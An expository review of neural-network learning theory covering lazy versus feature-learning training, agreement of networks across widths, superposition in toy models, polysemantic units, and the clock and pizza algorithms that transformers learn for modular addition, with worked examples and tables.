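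*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) proved that, under fairly general conditions on the random start, networks with one hidden layer become lazy whenever α·m, the output's scaling factor times the number of hidden units, grows without limit. The borderline case is α = 1/m. The paper also showed that a model of any size trains lazily if its starting output is zero and its output is multiplied by a large enough constant, so width isn't the underlying cause. Over a fixed training time, the distance the weights move is inversely proportional to that constant.

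Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases, doubling all the weights quadruples the output, so large starting weights push the network towards lazy training, provided the starting output stays small. In linear networks, large starting weights also leave traces in the final solution that are unrelated to the task.

### The same width with different scaling

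Simon, Kunin and colleagues illustrate the difference in their 2026 review, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, with an experiment adapted from Chizat and colleagues. They trained a student network with 200 ReLUs to reproduce the output of a teacher network with three. They multiplied the student's average contribution by 0.1 in one run and by 30 in another.

With the small multiplier, the incoming weights of the student's units grew and clustered around the directions of the three teacher units. With the large multiplier, the weights hardly moved, although the error still fell. The two students had the same architecture and task, but an analyst would find a few groups of similar units in the first and a wide spread of random responses in the second. So knowing that a network has 200 hidden units isn't enough to predict how many distinct roles they play.

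The difference can also affect behaviour on new inputs. In a version of this task with 100 inputs, Chizat and colleagues found that errors on new data rose with larger starting weights, then levelled off at those of the linearised model, which treats the output as a weighted sum of the changes in the weights. They also found that standard image classifiers became less accurate as training became lazier, and concluded that lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of such networks.

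Lazy training may still occur in practice. Simon and colleagues cite evidence (Malladi et al., 2023; Ren and Sutherland, 2025) that fine-tuning, which trains a language model further for a particular purpose, is nearly lazy. If so, most of a fine-tuned model's hidden structure would come from its earlier training.

In the lazy limit, the hidden units keep essentially the roles they had at the random start. Researchers can use the neural tangent kernel to calculate the learned function from the architecture and the data, and so predict the network's answers to new inputs. For any two inputs, this kernel measures how much a training step on one would change the output for the other.

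In the feature-learning limit, the theory describes how roles are distributed across the layer. Layers of 1,000 and 2,000 units should therefore resemble smaller and larger samples from the same population. An analyst could use this distribution to predict how common a role will be in a network with a different seed or width, but not which unit will have it.

### Large networks that first behave like small ones

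If wide and narrow networks learn components in the same order, a wide network partway through training should resemble a fully trained narrow one. In the earlier example with strengths of 9 and 3, a linear network with one hidden unit ends with only the stronger component. A wider network computes nearly the same function at time τ, before it has learned much of the weaker component.

In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) found a similar sequence in nonlinear networks that learned the NETtalk task. They trained networks with 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 hidden units and saved each one when it performed best on new words. They then trained a network with 800 hidden units and repeatedly compared its outputs on test data with those of the saved networks.

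As the large network trained, its outputs were closest first to those of the 10-unit network, then the 25-unit network, then the 50-unit network, and so on. The squared differences between networks were about 200 to 400, compared with about 1,600 between the networks and the correct answers, so the networks must have shared many of their errors. These results support generalising from a small network's behaviour to that of a large network earlier in training. Caruana and colleagues compared only inputs and outputs, so the results don't show whether the networks' hidden units worked in similar ways.

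The sequence helps explain why spare units did little harm in earlier experiments. If training stops at the right moment, an oversized network may behave much like one of the best size. Caruana and colleagues trained networks with up to 800 hidden units on seven tasks, using only 100 to 1,000 training examples per task. The largest networks did worse than smaller ones on only three tasks, and the differences were small. A network that was slightly too small usually did worse than one that was far too large.

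This tolerance of spare units depends on the training procedure. Caruana and colleagues trained networks to fit a curve with a gentle section and a more rapidly varying one, using either ordinary back-propagation or conjugate gradient, which uses the curvature of the error landscape to choose its steps. Conjugate gradient reached a lower training error, but large networks trained with it often overfitted the gentle section, while those trained with ordinary back-propagation fitted both sections well. The training procedure can therefore affect which function a network learns, even when the architecture and the error being minimised are the same.

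Caruana and colleagues suggest that ordinary back-propagation reaches simple functions first because it starts with small weights and needs many steps to make them large. This fits the linear theory, which doesn't prove it for logistic networks. Repeating the NETtalk comparison with large starting weights would be useful, since lazy training might not produce the same sequence.

### Agreement across widths in modern networks

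Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, examined the outputs and hidden activity of much larger networks. They used the maximal update parameterization, a scaling that preserves feature learning in deep networks as width grows. Width meant the number of channels in each layer of the image classifiers. In the language models, it meant the number of values that represent each word or piece of a word, and other parts of the model grew in proportion.

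In the main experiments, the networks were trained on new data throughout or, for ImageNet, on randomly altered versions of the same images. Early in training, sufficiently wide networks had nearly identical errors and gave similar scores to the correct answer on individual test items. This agreement lasted longer on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Width needed for close agreement | Length of training |
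|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, small images | about 128 | one pass through five million images |
| ImageNet, larger and more varied images | about 512 | four passes |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | about 4,000 | one pass |

These widths are within the range that designers use. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had a width of up to 12,288.

The hidden layers also became more alike as width increased. Vyas and colleagues found that the similarities between hidden patterns approached those of the widest network they had trained. So did the language models' attention matrices, which record how strongly each word draws on others. The distribution of inputs to individual hidden units changed during training but looked much the same at every large width. The feature-learning limit predicts this. These findings are stronger evidence than Caruana's because they concern representations as well as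 behaviour, though two networks could match on these measures and still use different strategies.

On the harder tasks, narrower networks fell behind the widest one as training continued, and the wider a network was, the longer it kept up. Part of the gap came from variance between random seeds, which was inversely proportional to width. Averaging the outputs of several networks removed this variance, but an average of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network. Narrow networks therefore shared a disadvantage, and training more of them would not show everything about how a wide one behaves.

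Vyas and colleagues traced some of this disadvantage to the neural tangent kernel. In a simple lazy network, reducing the width had little effect on how quickly the network learned along each component of the kernel, but it put more of the task into the slow components. They found a similar pattern in kernels taken from trained image classifiers. So a narrow network can be slower to learn a function even when it has enough hidden units to represent it.

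The agreement was also more limited when networks saw the same training images many times. On a subset of CIFAR-5m, differences in training error persisted even at the largest widths, although differences on test images almost disappeared. When half the labels were wrong, some averages of narrow networks did better than averages of wider ones. Vyas and colleagues also didn't find the same consistency when they scaled the networks in other ways. Comparing two widths can therefore be misleading if the designer changes the number of units without adjusting the scaling.

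### How far the theory reaches

Many theorists assume that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations of infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They suggest that it would be false if finite size gave some general benefit that designers couldn't obtain in any other way. The results with wrong labels are only weak evidence of such a benefit, because they come from one dataset and from repeated training on the same images.

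The exact results apply mostly to simplified networks. In 2025, several groups, including Erba and colleagues and Ben Arous and colleagues, analyzed networks whose hidden units square their weighted sums. These networks are nonlinear and can learn features, so they are closer to practical networks than linear ones are. Simon and colleagues regard this work as progress but point out that each solvable model describes only part of what nonlinear networks do, and that no theory yet unifies these models.

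Some of the linear theory carries over to networks with other kinds of layers. Simon and colleagues report that these networks have their own conserved quantities, and that ordinary training, which uses random batches of data and steps of finite size, breaks these conservation laws only slightly and in predictable ways. An analyst who knows a network's initial weights can therefore sometimes rule out certain final weights.

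As with width, designers can scale depth in more than one way, shrinking each layer's effect in proportion to 1/depth or 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Dey and colleagues that transformers approaching the two resulting limits reach qualitatively different solutions. So what a network learns depends on this scaling as well as on its architecture.

Designers usually add training data as they enlarge a network. A theory that increases width while holding the data fixed describes a network that can fit every training example perfectly, so it can't explain how error falls as models grow. Vyas and colleagues also limit their claim to networks of different widths trained for the same length of time. If wider networks train for longer, they may learn finer details of the task that narrower networks did not, and the agreement between widths could disappear again.

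## Networks with too few or more than enough units for their features

A linear network with two hidden units learns the two strongest components of its task and loses the rest. With a nonlinear function at the output, an equally narrow network can keep more. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how this works in small networks trained on artificial data. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large network, but researchers choose the features in artificial data. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has units by using overlapping directions.

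### The toy model

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into m hidden activities and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden units are linear, and only the outputs use the ReLU. Column i of W, written W_i, lists the weights from feature i to the m hidden units, so it gives the feature's direction in the space of hidden activities. Training minimises a squared error in which each feature has an importance I_i:

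L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

Without the ReLU, the error has roughly the following form, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues:

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of length 1. The second measures interference, which occurs whenever two directions are not at right angles. In m dimensions, at most m directions can all be at right angles to each other. The linear network never gains by representing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important ones.

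The ReLU makes some interference harmless. If only feature i is active, with a value of 1, the interference with feature j becomes

I_j · ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

When the two directions point away from each other, the product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap. But both effects depend on few features being active at once. When features are dense, with most active most of the time, the network again keeps only the m most important.

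### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two hidden units for five equally important features, each active 5 per cent of the time. The best solution that Elhage and colleagues found arranges the five feature directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, the cosine of that angle. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If the directions have length 1 and there are no biases, a feature that is active alone with a value of 1 produces the correct output of 1 for itself, a false output of 0.31 for each neighbour and zero for the other two.

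A short calculation compares this with two alternatives. Each error below is an average over the five features, with one feature at a time set to 1.

| Arrangement | Features represented | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions at right angles | 2 | 0.60 |
| Two pairs of opposite directions | 4 | 0.20 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.19 |

The pentagon works badly when two features are active together. If they aren't neighbours, the network gives each an output of only 0.19, and gives 0.62 to the inactive feature between them. Only 2.3 per cent of inputs contain two or more active features when each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, but 81 per cent do when each is active half the time, so this arrangement doesn't work for dense features.

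Biases can reduce the interference, but they make intermediate feature values come out too low. A bias of −0.45 with slightly longer directions would remove the false outputs in the one-feature case and still give 1 for the active feature, but a feature with a value of 0.5 would come out as 0.28. The trained networks had a slight negative bias.

The pentagon is only slightly better than the two pairs, so a change in the data can make the pairs better. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer than the others, the pentagon first became distorted. Once that feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the rest, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs and left that feature out. Training does not easily move a network from one arrangement to the other, so the researchers trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest error. Their results describe the best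 structure for a given width and type of data, which a single training run may not find.

### Width, sparsity and importance together

The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Elhage and colleagues kept the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, along with how often the features were active. They plotted the results as a phase diagram, a map of which solution occurs under which conditions. The unit could represent the first feature, the second, or both with weights of opposite sign, and the boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

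We can approximate the boundaries by comparing the errors. Let each feature be active with probability p, and let the second have importance I, which is at most 1. Dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4), if its output is fixed at the feature's average value. Storing both with weights of 1 and −1 causes errors only when both are active, at a cost of p²(1 + I)/6. Sharing the unit is therefore better when

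p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

| Importance of the second feature | Features share the unit if each is active less often than |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% of the time |
| 0.5 | 44% of the time |
| 1 | 57% of the time |

If the second feature is more important, the same limits apply with the roles reversed. So the width alone doesn't determine what this single hidden unit represents, but someone who also knows how sparse and important the features are can predict it well.

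Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who reproduced the experiment, found a further solution in which both weights are about 0.71 and have the same sign, so the network's output doesn't distinguish the two features. This solution appears when both features are important and frequently active. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other nonlinear functions.

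Whether features occur together affects which ones share a dimension. In the toy model, features that always occur together tend to get directions at right angles, while features that never do tend to get opposite directions. Findings about one network might therefore generalise to another, because the pairings depend partly on the data and not only on the random seed.

In a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

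D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. In the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)² = 2.5, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats such shares as a capacity whose total can't exceed the number of dimensions. In the networks Elhage and colleagues trained, the shares clustered at particular fractions, including a half for opposite pairs and two thirds for triangles. The researchers suspected that this neat geometry was partly peculiar to their model.

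### From directions to unit roles

In the toy model, we can rotate all the directions together without changing any output, so there is no reason for a feature to line up with a particular hidden unit. If we apply a ReLU to each hidden unit, we can no longer rotate the directions freely. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of this kind at each level of sparsity, each with ten features of decreasing importance and five hidden units. The table describes some of the solutions with the lowest error.

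| How often each feature is active | Roles of the five hidden units |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Each represents one feature |
| 20 to 50% | Three represent one feature each, and two share another three |
| 5 to 8% | All five are shared, and together represent eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of units |

Five units form ten pairs, so the last solution can represent each feature with its own pair. Units that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic. The same architecture can produce anywhere from zero to five polysemantic units, depending on how sparse the data is.

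These networks only had to copy their inputs, so Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute absolute values. Two ReLU units can do this exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six hidden units, the network learned this solution. With 100 features and 40 units, each unit served a single feature when features were dense. Because each absolute value takes two units, the network could compute at most 20 of them this way. When each feature was active only once in 1,000 inputs, every unit served many features.

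Sparse data can change the hidden units' strategy as well as their roles, and some of the shared units used a strategy that would be hard to predict from the exact solution. For example, one unit might receive feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, and send its activity to A's output with a weight of ½ and to B's output with a weight of 2. Feature A then produces the right value at its own output but a false value of 4 at B's, while B changes A's output by only ¼. A second hidden unit suppresses B's output when A is active.

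### How many units are enough

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, gradually widened the original toy model, which has linear hidden units. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features nevertheless had directions of substantial length, while the rest had almost none. Because the features were interchangeable, only chance in the starting weights or the training data must have determined which ones the network kept. Two random seeds could therefore lead to the same number of represented features but not the same features.

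As the width grew, the represented share rose until it included every feature. Guo and colleagues estimate that the width at which this happens is proportional to

E · log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features and n is the total. With 50 active out of 10,000, the expression gives about 265. Doubling the total raises it only to about 300, while doubling the number of active features raises it to about 460. The true width also depends on a constant factor, but the comparison shows that the number of features active at once matters much more than the total. When some features were more common than others, the network tended to keep the common ones first and needed a greater width to represent them all.

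Even the narrow networks that left features out represented more features than they had hidden units. A network can therefore use superposition and still leave some features out. Above the critical width, every feature has a direction, and extra hidden units mainly reduce the overlap between these directions.

### Sharing a unit by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can share units even when a network has well over one unit per feature, so a shortage of units is not the only reason for sharing. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on their work, describes a version of the toy model without biases, whose inputs each have one active feature. Training adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activities, which favors using few units for each feature.

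Each feature starts with small random weights to all the hidden units. Apart from a constant factor, training increases the size of a weight w at a rate of (1 − |W_i|²)·|w|, while the penalty reduces it at the constant rate λ. A weight therefore grows only if its size is above

λ / (1 − |W_i|²)

For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 to three hidden units, and λ is 0.1. The threshold is 0.26, so the first two weights grow and the third shrinks. By the time the first two have reached about 0.72 and 0.56, the third has fallen to zero and the threshold has risen to about 0.6. The second weight then shrinks as well, leaving only the first unit to represent the feature. The unit with the largest starting weight is usually the one that remains.

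Two features have their largest starting weights at the same unit with probability 1/m. If these weights have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one of them loses its place there. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the output ReLUs can tell the two features apart and nothing pushes either of them out. With n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of shared units is

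n(n − 1)/2 · 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

The table applies this to 256 features.

| Hidden units | Expected number shared | Share of all hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.006% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 to 4,096 hidden units, and the numbers of shared units agreed fairly well with the formula. An analyst can therefore predict how many units two features will share, but needs the starting weights to predict which units and which features. Making accidental sharing rare by widening the network takes a number of units comparable to the square of the number of features.

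The report proposes, but does not test, a less demanding remedy based on the kind of splitting described earlier for XOR networks. An engineer would copy a shared unit, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming weights and continue training, hoping that each copy would take over one feature.

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on features never occurring together. If two features with opposite weights are equally active, they cancel in the hidden unit and the network outputs zero for both, so training on such inputs would push them apart. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. They also acknowledged that designers seldom use the penalty used in the paper. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that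 noise can also preserve accidental sharing, and that Lecomte and colleagues observed the phenomenon in trained models.

A polysemantic unit is therefore weak evidence that a network has too few units. The review recommends the stricter test of showing that more features can be recovered from a layer than it has units.

### Superposition and the benefit of width

Superposition may also help explain why wider language models make better predictions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied the amount of superposition in the toy model without changing the width or the data. They adjusted weight decay, or replaced it with a rule that pushes each feature's vector towards length 1. With strong weight decay, the number of represented features was close to the number of hidden units, while with the replacement rule nearly all the features were represented.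 In this model, the training procedure can determine whether a narrow layer drops features or represents them in superposition.

Extra width helps the two kinds of network differently. When there is little superposition, most of the error comes from features the network has left out, so the error depends on how common those features are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^1.5, then in theory the error should be proportional to 1/√m, where m is the width. Doubling the width would then remove about 29 per cent of the error.

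Under strong superposition, most of the error comes from overlaps. The average squared overlap of two random vectors of length 1 in m dimensions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the error. Liu and colleagues found this relation for a wide range of feature frequencies, though the error fell faster when the frequencies were very uneven.

They then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token, a word or piece of a word, as a feature, and used the final table of weights, which turns hidden activity into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between tokens was roughly proportional to 1/m. The part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of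 0.88.

These exponents are close to the toy model's prediction of 1, but they don't establish superposition as the cause. The squared overlap of random directions would also average 1/m, so the overlaps alone don't show that training arranged the tokens in a useful way. The larger models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues had to assume that the error due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also mention a theory that error is inversely proportional to width because many parts of a network do the same job and their noise averages out, but they think it applies mainly to networks with more units than they need.

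### Is the toy model a good guide to large networks?

Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their results generalise. Their best evidence that they do was that the toy model reproduces several observations about larger networks. Layers in those networks often contain both polysemantic units and units with a single clear role. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, polysemantic units are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer. Independent researchers reproduced the basic results, which rules out a simple programming error but doesn't show that the toy model resembles real networks.

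One objection is that the toy model receives a ready-made list of independent features, while a real network has to construct its features and may not have a definite number of them. The absolute-value experiment shows that superposition can do more than store information, but it covers just one simple computation. The language-model test avoids the uncertainty about the number of features by using tokens, whose number is known, so it concerns only the final table of weights. Researchers who want to count features in the middle layers have to use indirect methods such as sparse autoencoders.

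People can also mistake a unit for polysemantic when it isn't. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs with different meanings may contain the same word. A unit that responds to both river banks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank", and so have only one role.

If superposition is common in large networks, it makes their weights harder to interpret. In the pentagon, each feature affects its neighbours' outputs with a strength of 0.31, although the task doesn't connect them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) regard such weights as a central obstacle to explaining how a network behaves in general, beyond particular examples. These interference weights are also a poor basis for generalising from one network to another, because five interchangeable features can be arranged around a pentagon in 12 ways. Two networks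 can therefore have the same geometry and perform equally well, but differ in which pairs of features interfere.

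## Networks that learn modular addition

When a network learns modular addition, researchers can often write its strategy down as an explicit algorithm. Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The network receives two numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, as arbitrary symbols. It scores every possible answer c and chooses the one with the highest score.

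### Addition as rotation

Suppose we place the numbers around a circle and give the number t the angle wt, where

w = 2πk/p

and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. A full turn leaves a point where it was, just as adding p leaves a remainder unchanged, so adding two angles performs modular addition.

A network can store each angle as a cosine and a sine. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

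cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

A third identity compares the sum with each candidate answer:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the cosines of the two inputs are −0.90 and −0.22 and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which is the position of the number 1 on the circle.

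The hard part for a network is multiplying the cosines and sines of a and b, since a weighted sum can't multiply two inputs. Comparing the result with c needs only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each answer and can serve as weights to the output for c.

The table shows the scores for p = 7 at each of the three possible frequencies.

| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
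|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer has the highest score at every frequency, but two wrong answers score 0.62 at each one. Adding the scores across frequencies increases the right answer's lead, because different wrong answers score highly at different frequencies.

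### The algorithm in a trained transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned this algorithm in training. The transformer had one layer of attention, which combines information from the two numbers, followed by 512 hidden ReLUs. With p = 113 there are 12,769 possible input pairs, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them.

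The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Two of its four attention heads approximately multiplied waves of a single frequency, and the hidden layer held the cosines and sines of the sums. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 each responded mainly to one frequency and affected the output scores only through waves of that frequency.

Nanda and colleagues then tested this description by changing the network. Replacing the activity of those 433 units with fitted formulas left the network's accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five made them slightly better.

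The network first memorised the training pairs and began to answer new pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through them. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network had been building the rotation algorithm during the delay, and that its accuracy on new pairs rose when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, their networks never generalised.

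One network can therefore use two strategies at different times with the same accuracy on the training pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, still endorses this account. It also cites later work by Varma and colleagues, who explain the switch as a competition between the strategies in which weight decay favours the more efficient one.

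### The same algorithm with different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same architecture but different seeds. All four used the rotation algorithm, but with different frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

There are 56 different frequencies, because k and 113 − k give the same cosines. Of the ten pairs of networks, three share one frequency each and the other seven share none. If each network's frequencies were drawn at random, we would expect 2.8 matches across the ten pairs, so these five networks provide no evidence that training produces some frequencies more often than others.

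When p is prime, addition modulo p does not favour any frequency over the others. We can multiply every number by the same non-zero constant and the sums still hold. With p = 7, for example, doubling turns 3 + 5 = 1 into 6 + 3 = 2. This relabelling turns one frequency into another, so only the starting weights or the choice of training pairs can favour one over the rest. Someone who has studied one of these networks can predict that another will use a few frequencies, but not which ones.

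Two networks can use the same strategy but represent different numbers as similar, because their frequencies differ. At frequency 14 with p = 113, the numbers 0 and 8 are only about 3 degrees apart on the circle. In the network with seed 1, they are at least 50 degrees apart on all four circles.

The training procedure affects how many frequencies a network uses. With weight decay, the one-layer networks for p = 113 used between two and five. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off randomly chosen hidden units during training, and these networks used between five and nine frequencies. The researchers suggest that dropout makes redundancy useful, since the network has to keep working when some of its units are off.

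### The clock and the pizza

A network can contain circles without multiplying cosines and sines. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained with p = 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm just described, which the paper calls the clock. The other had constant attention, so it always gave a and b equal weight, and used an algorithm the paper calls the pizza.

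Both algorithms begin by placing a and b on a circle. The clock multiplies their coordinates to find the angle of the sum. The pizza instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the circle into slices, which give the pizza algorithm its name. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

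A midpoint can fall on either side of the centre, so the network needs a calculation that gives the same result for both sides. Doubling the midpoint's angle achieves this, because two opposite directions differ by 180 degrees and become identical when doubled. Absolute values do the doubling approximately:

cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

The error is never more than about 0.17. Since two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, four hidden units are enough for this version of the doubled cosine, and another four for the sine. The pizza's score for each answer is then

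|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues found that real networks combine more units in a more complicated way. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they established the doubling by listing the hidden layer's outputs for all inputs, without explaining how the layer produced them. It describes the units as performing numerical integration, with a sum over many units approximating an integral. On that account, extra units can make the calculation more accurate without changing the strategy.

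The pizza's score equals the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table compares the two scores for four pairs that add up to 1 modulo p, with p = 7 and k = 1.

| Pair | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3, 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2, 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The numbers 2 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the lines meet. When p is even, some pairs are exactly opposite, and the pizza algorithm can't distinguish their sums at all. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. At frequency 2, the pizza score for 2 and 6 rises to 0.90.

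### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues devised two tests to determine which algorithm each network used, since both networks answered every question correctly and their answers alone couldn't show this.

One test, gradient symmetricity, compares how an output score responds to small changes in the coordinates of a and b. It measures how closely the two responses match in direction, where 1 means perfect agreement. The pizza algorithm first averages the coordinates of a and b, so it responds in the same way to changes in either. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The network with constant attention scored 0.99 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.33.

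The other test, distance irrelevance, uses only the score for the right answer. It is

q = (average spread among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (spread among all pairs)

where the spread is the standard deviation. In an ideal pizza, all pairs with the same difference have the same score, so q is zero. In a clock, knowing the difference between a and b doesn't help to predict the score, so q is higher. The values were 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the other. A strategy can therefore leave a trace in a network's scores even when it makes no difference to the answers.

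Zhong and colleagues also tested each network with only some of its circles. With one circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and its errors depended on the difference between a and b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, the pizza network reached 91.4 per cent and the clock network was perfect. Predicting how damage affects a network therefore requires knowing which algorithm it uses.

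The pizza network also had three extra circles, on which pairs of numbers that were nearly opposite on the main circles were close together. These extra circles could correct the pizza method's weakness on such pairs, but they had little influence on the final answers. The researchers suspect that the extra circles were useful early in training and that weight decay later suppressed them. If so, part of the representation is left over from earlier in training and is a poor guide to how the trained network computes its answers.

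### How width and attention affect the choice

Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with different widths and attention rates to see when each algorithm appears. Width is the size of the vectors that pass between layers, and it ranged from 32 to 512. The attention rate ranged from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention), with values in between mixing the two.

Networks with high attention rates mostly learned the clock, and those with low rates mostly learned the pizza. The attention rate above which the clock became more common rose almost linearly with width. So at some intermediate rates, a narrow network would tend to learn the clock and a wide one the pizza. This is unusually direct evidence that width can affect a network's strategy as well as the roles of its units.

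Zhong and colleagues explain the boundary by what each part of the network computes easily. Attention can do the multiplication that the clock requires, and ReLUs can compute the absolute values that the pizza requires. As width grows, the vectors that feed the ReLUs get larger, but each attention weight is still a single number, so the pizza becomes more likely. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. The sweep also doesn't show whether the boundary would move if the designer rescaled the weights and learning rate as width increased, a change that made a large difference in the work of Vyas and colleagues.

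The plots can be read as showing a sharp boundary between the algorithms or a gradual one. The paper describes sharp transitions, but the boundary comes from a statistical fit that finds where one result becomes more likely than the other. The paper also describes the change as continuous, and suggests that some networks near the boundary are hybrids that use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others. Finding the clock on one circle of such a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses it on all of them.

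The map also leaves out most of the networks, because it includes only those that arranged their numbers on nearly perfect circles. These were 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and nobody in this study worked out their algorithms. So width and attention rate don't predict whether a network will use a circular algorithm, but if it does, they predict fairly well which one.

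### When theory predicts every frequency

The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used only a few frequencies, but under other conditions theory predicts that a network will use them all. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, analysed a network with one hidden layer whose units square their weighted sums. Its score for answer c is

f(a, b, c) = Σ_i (u_i(a) + v_i(b))² · w_i(c)

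where u_i(a) and v_i(b) are the weights from the two inputs to hidden unit i, and w_i(c) is the weight from that unit to output c.

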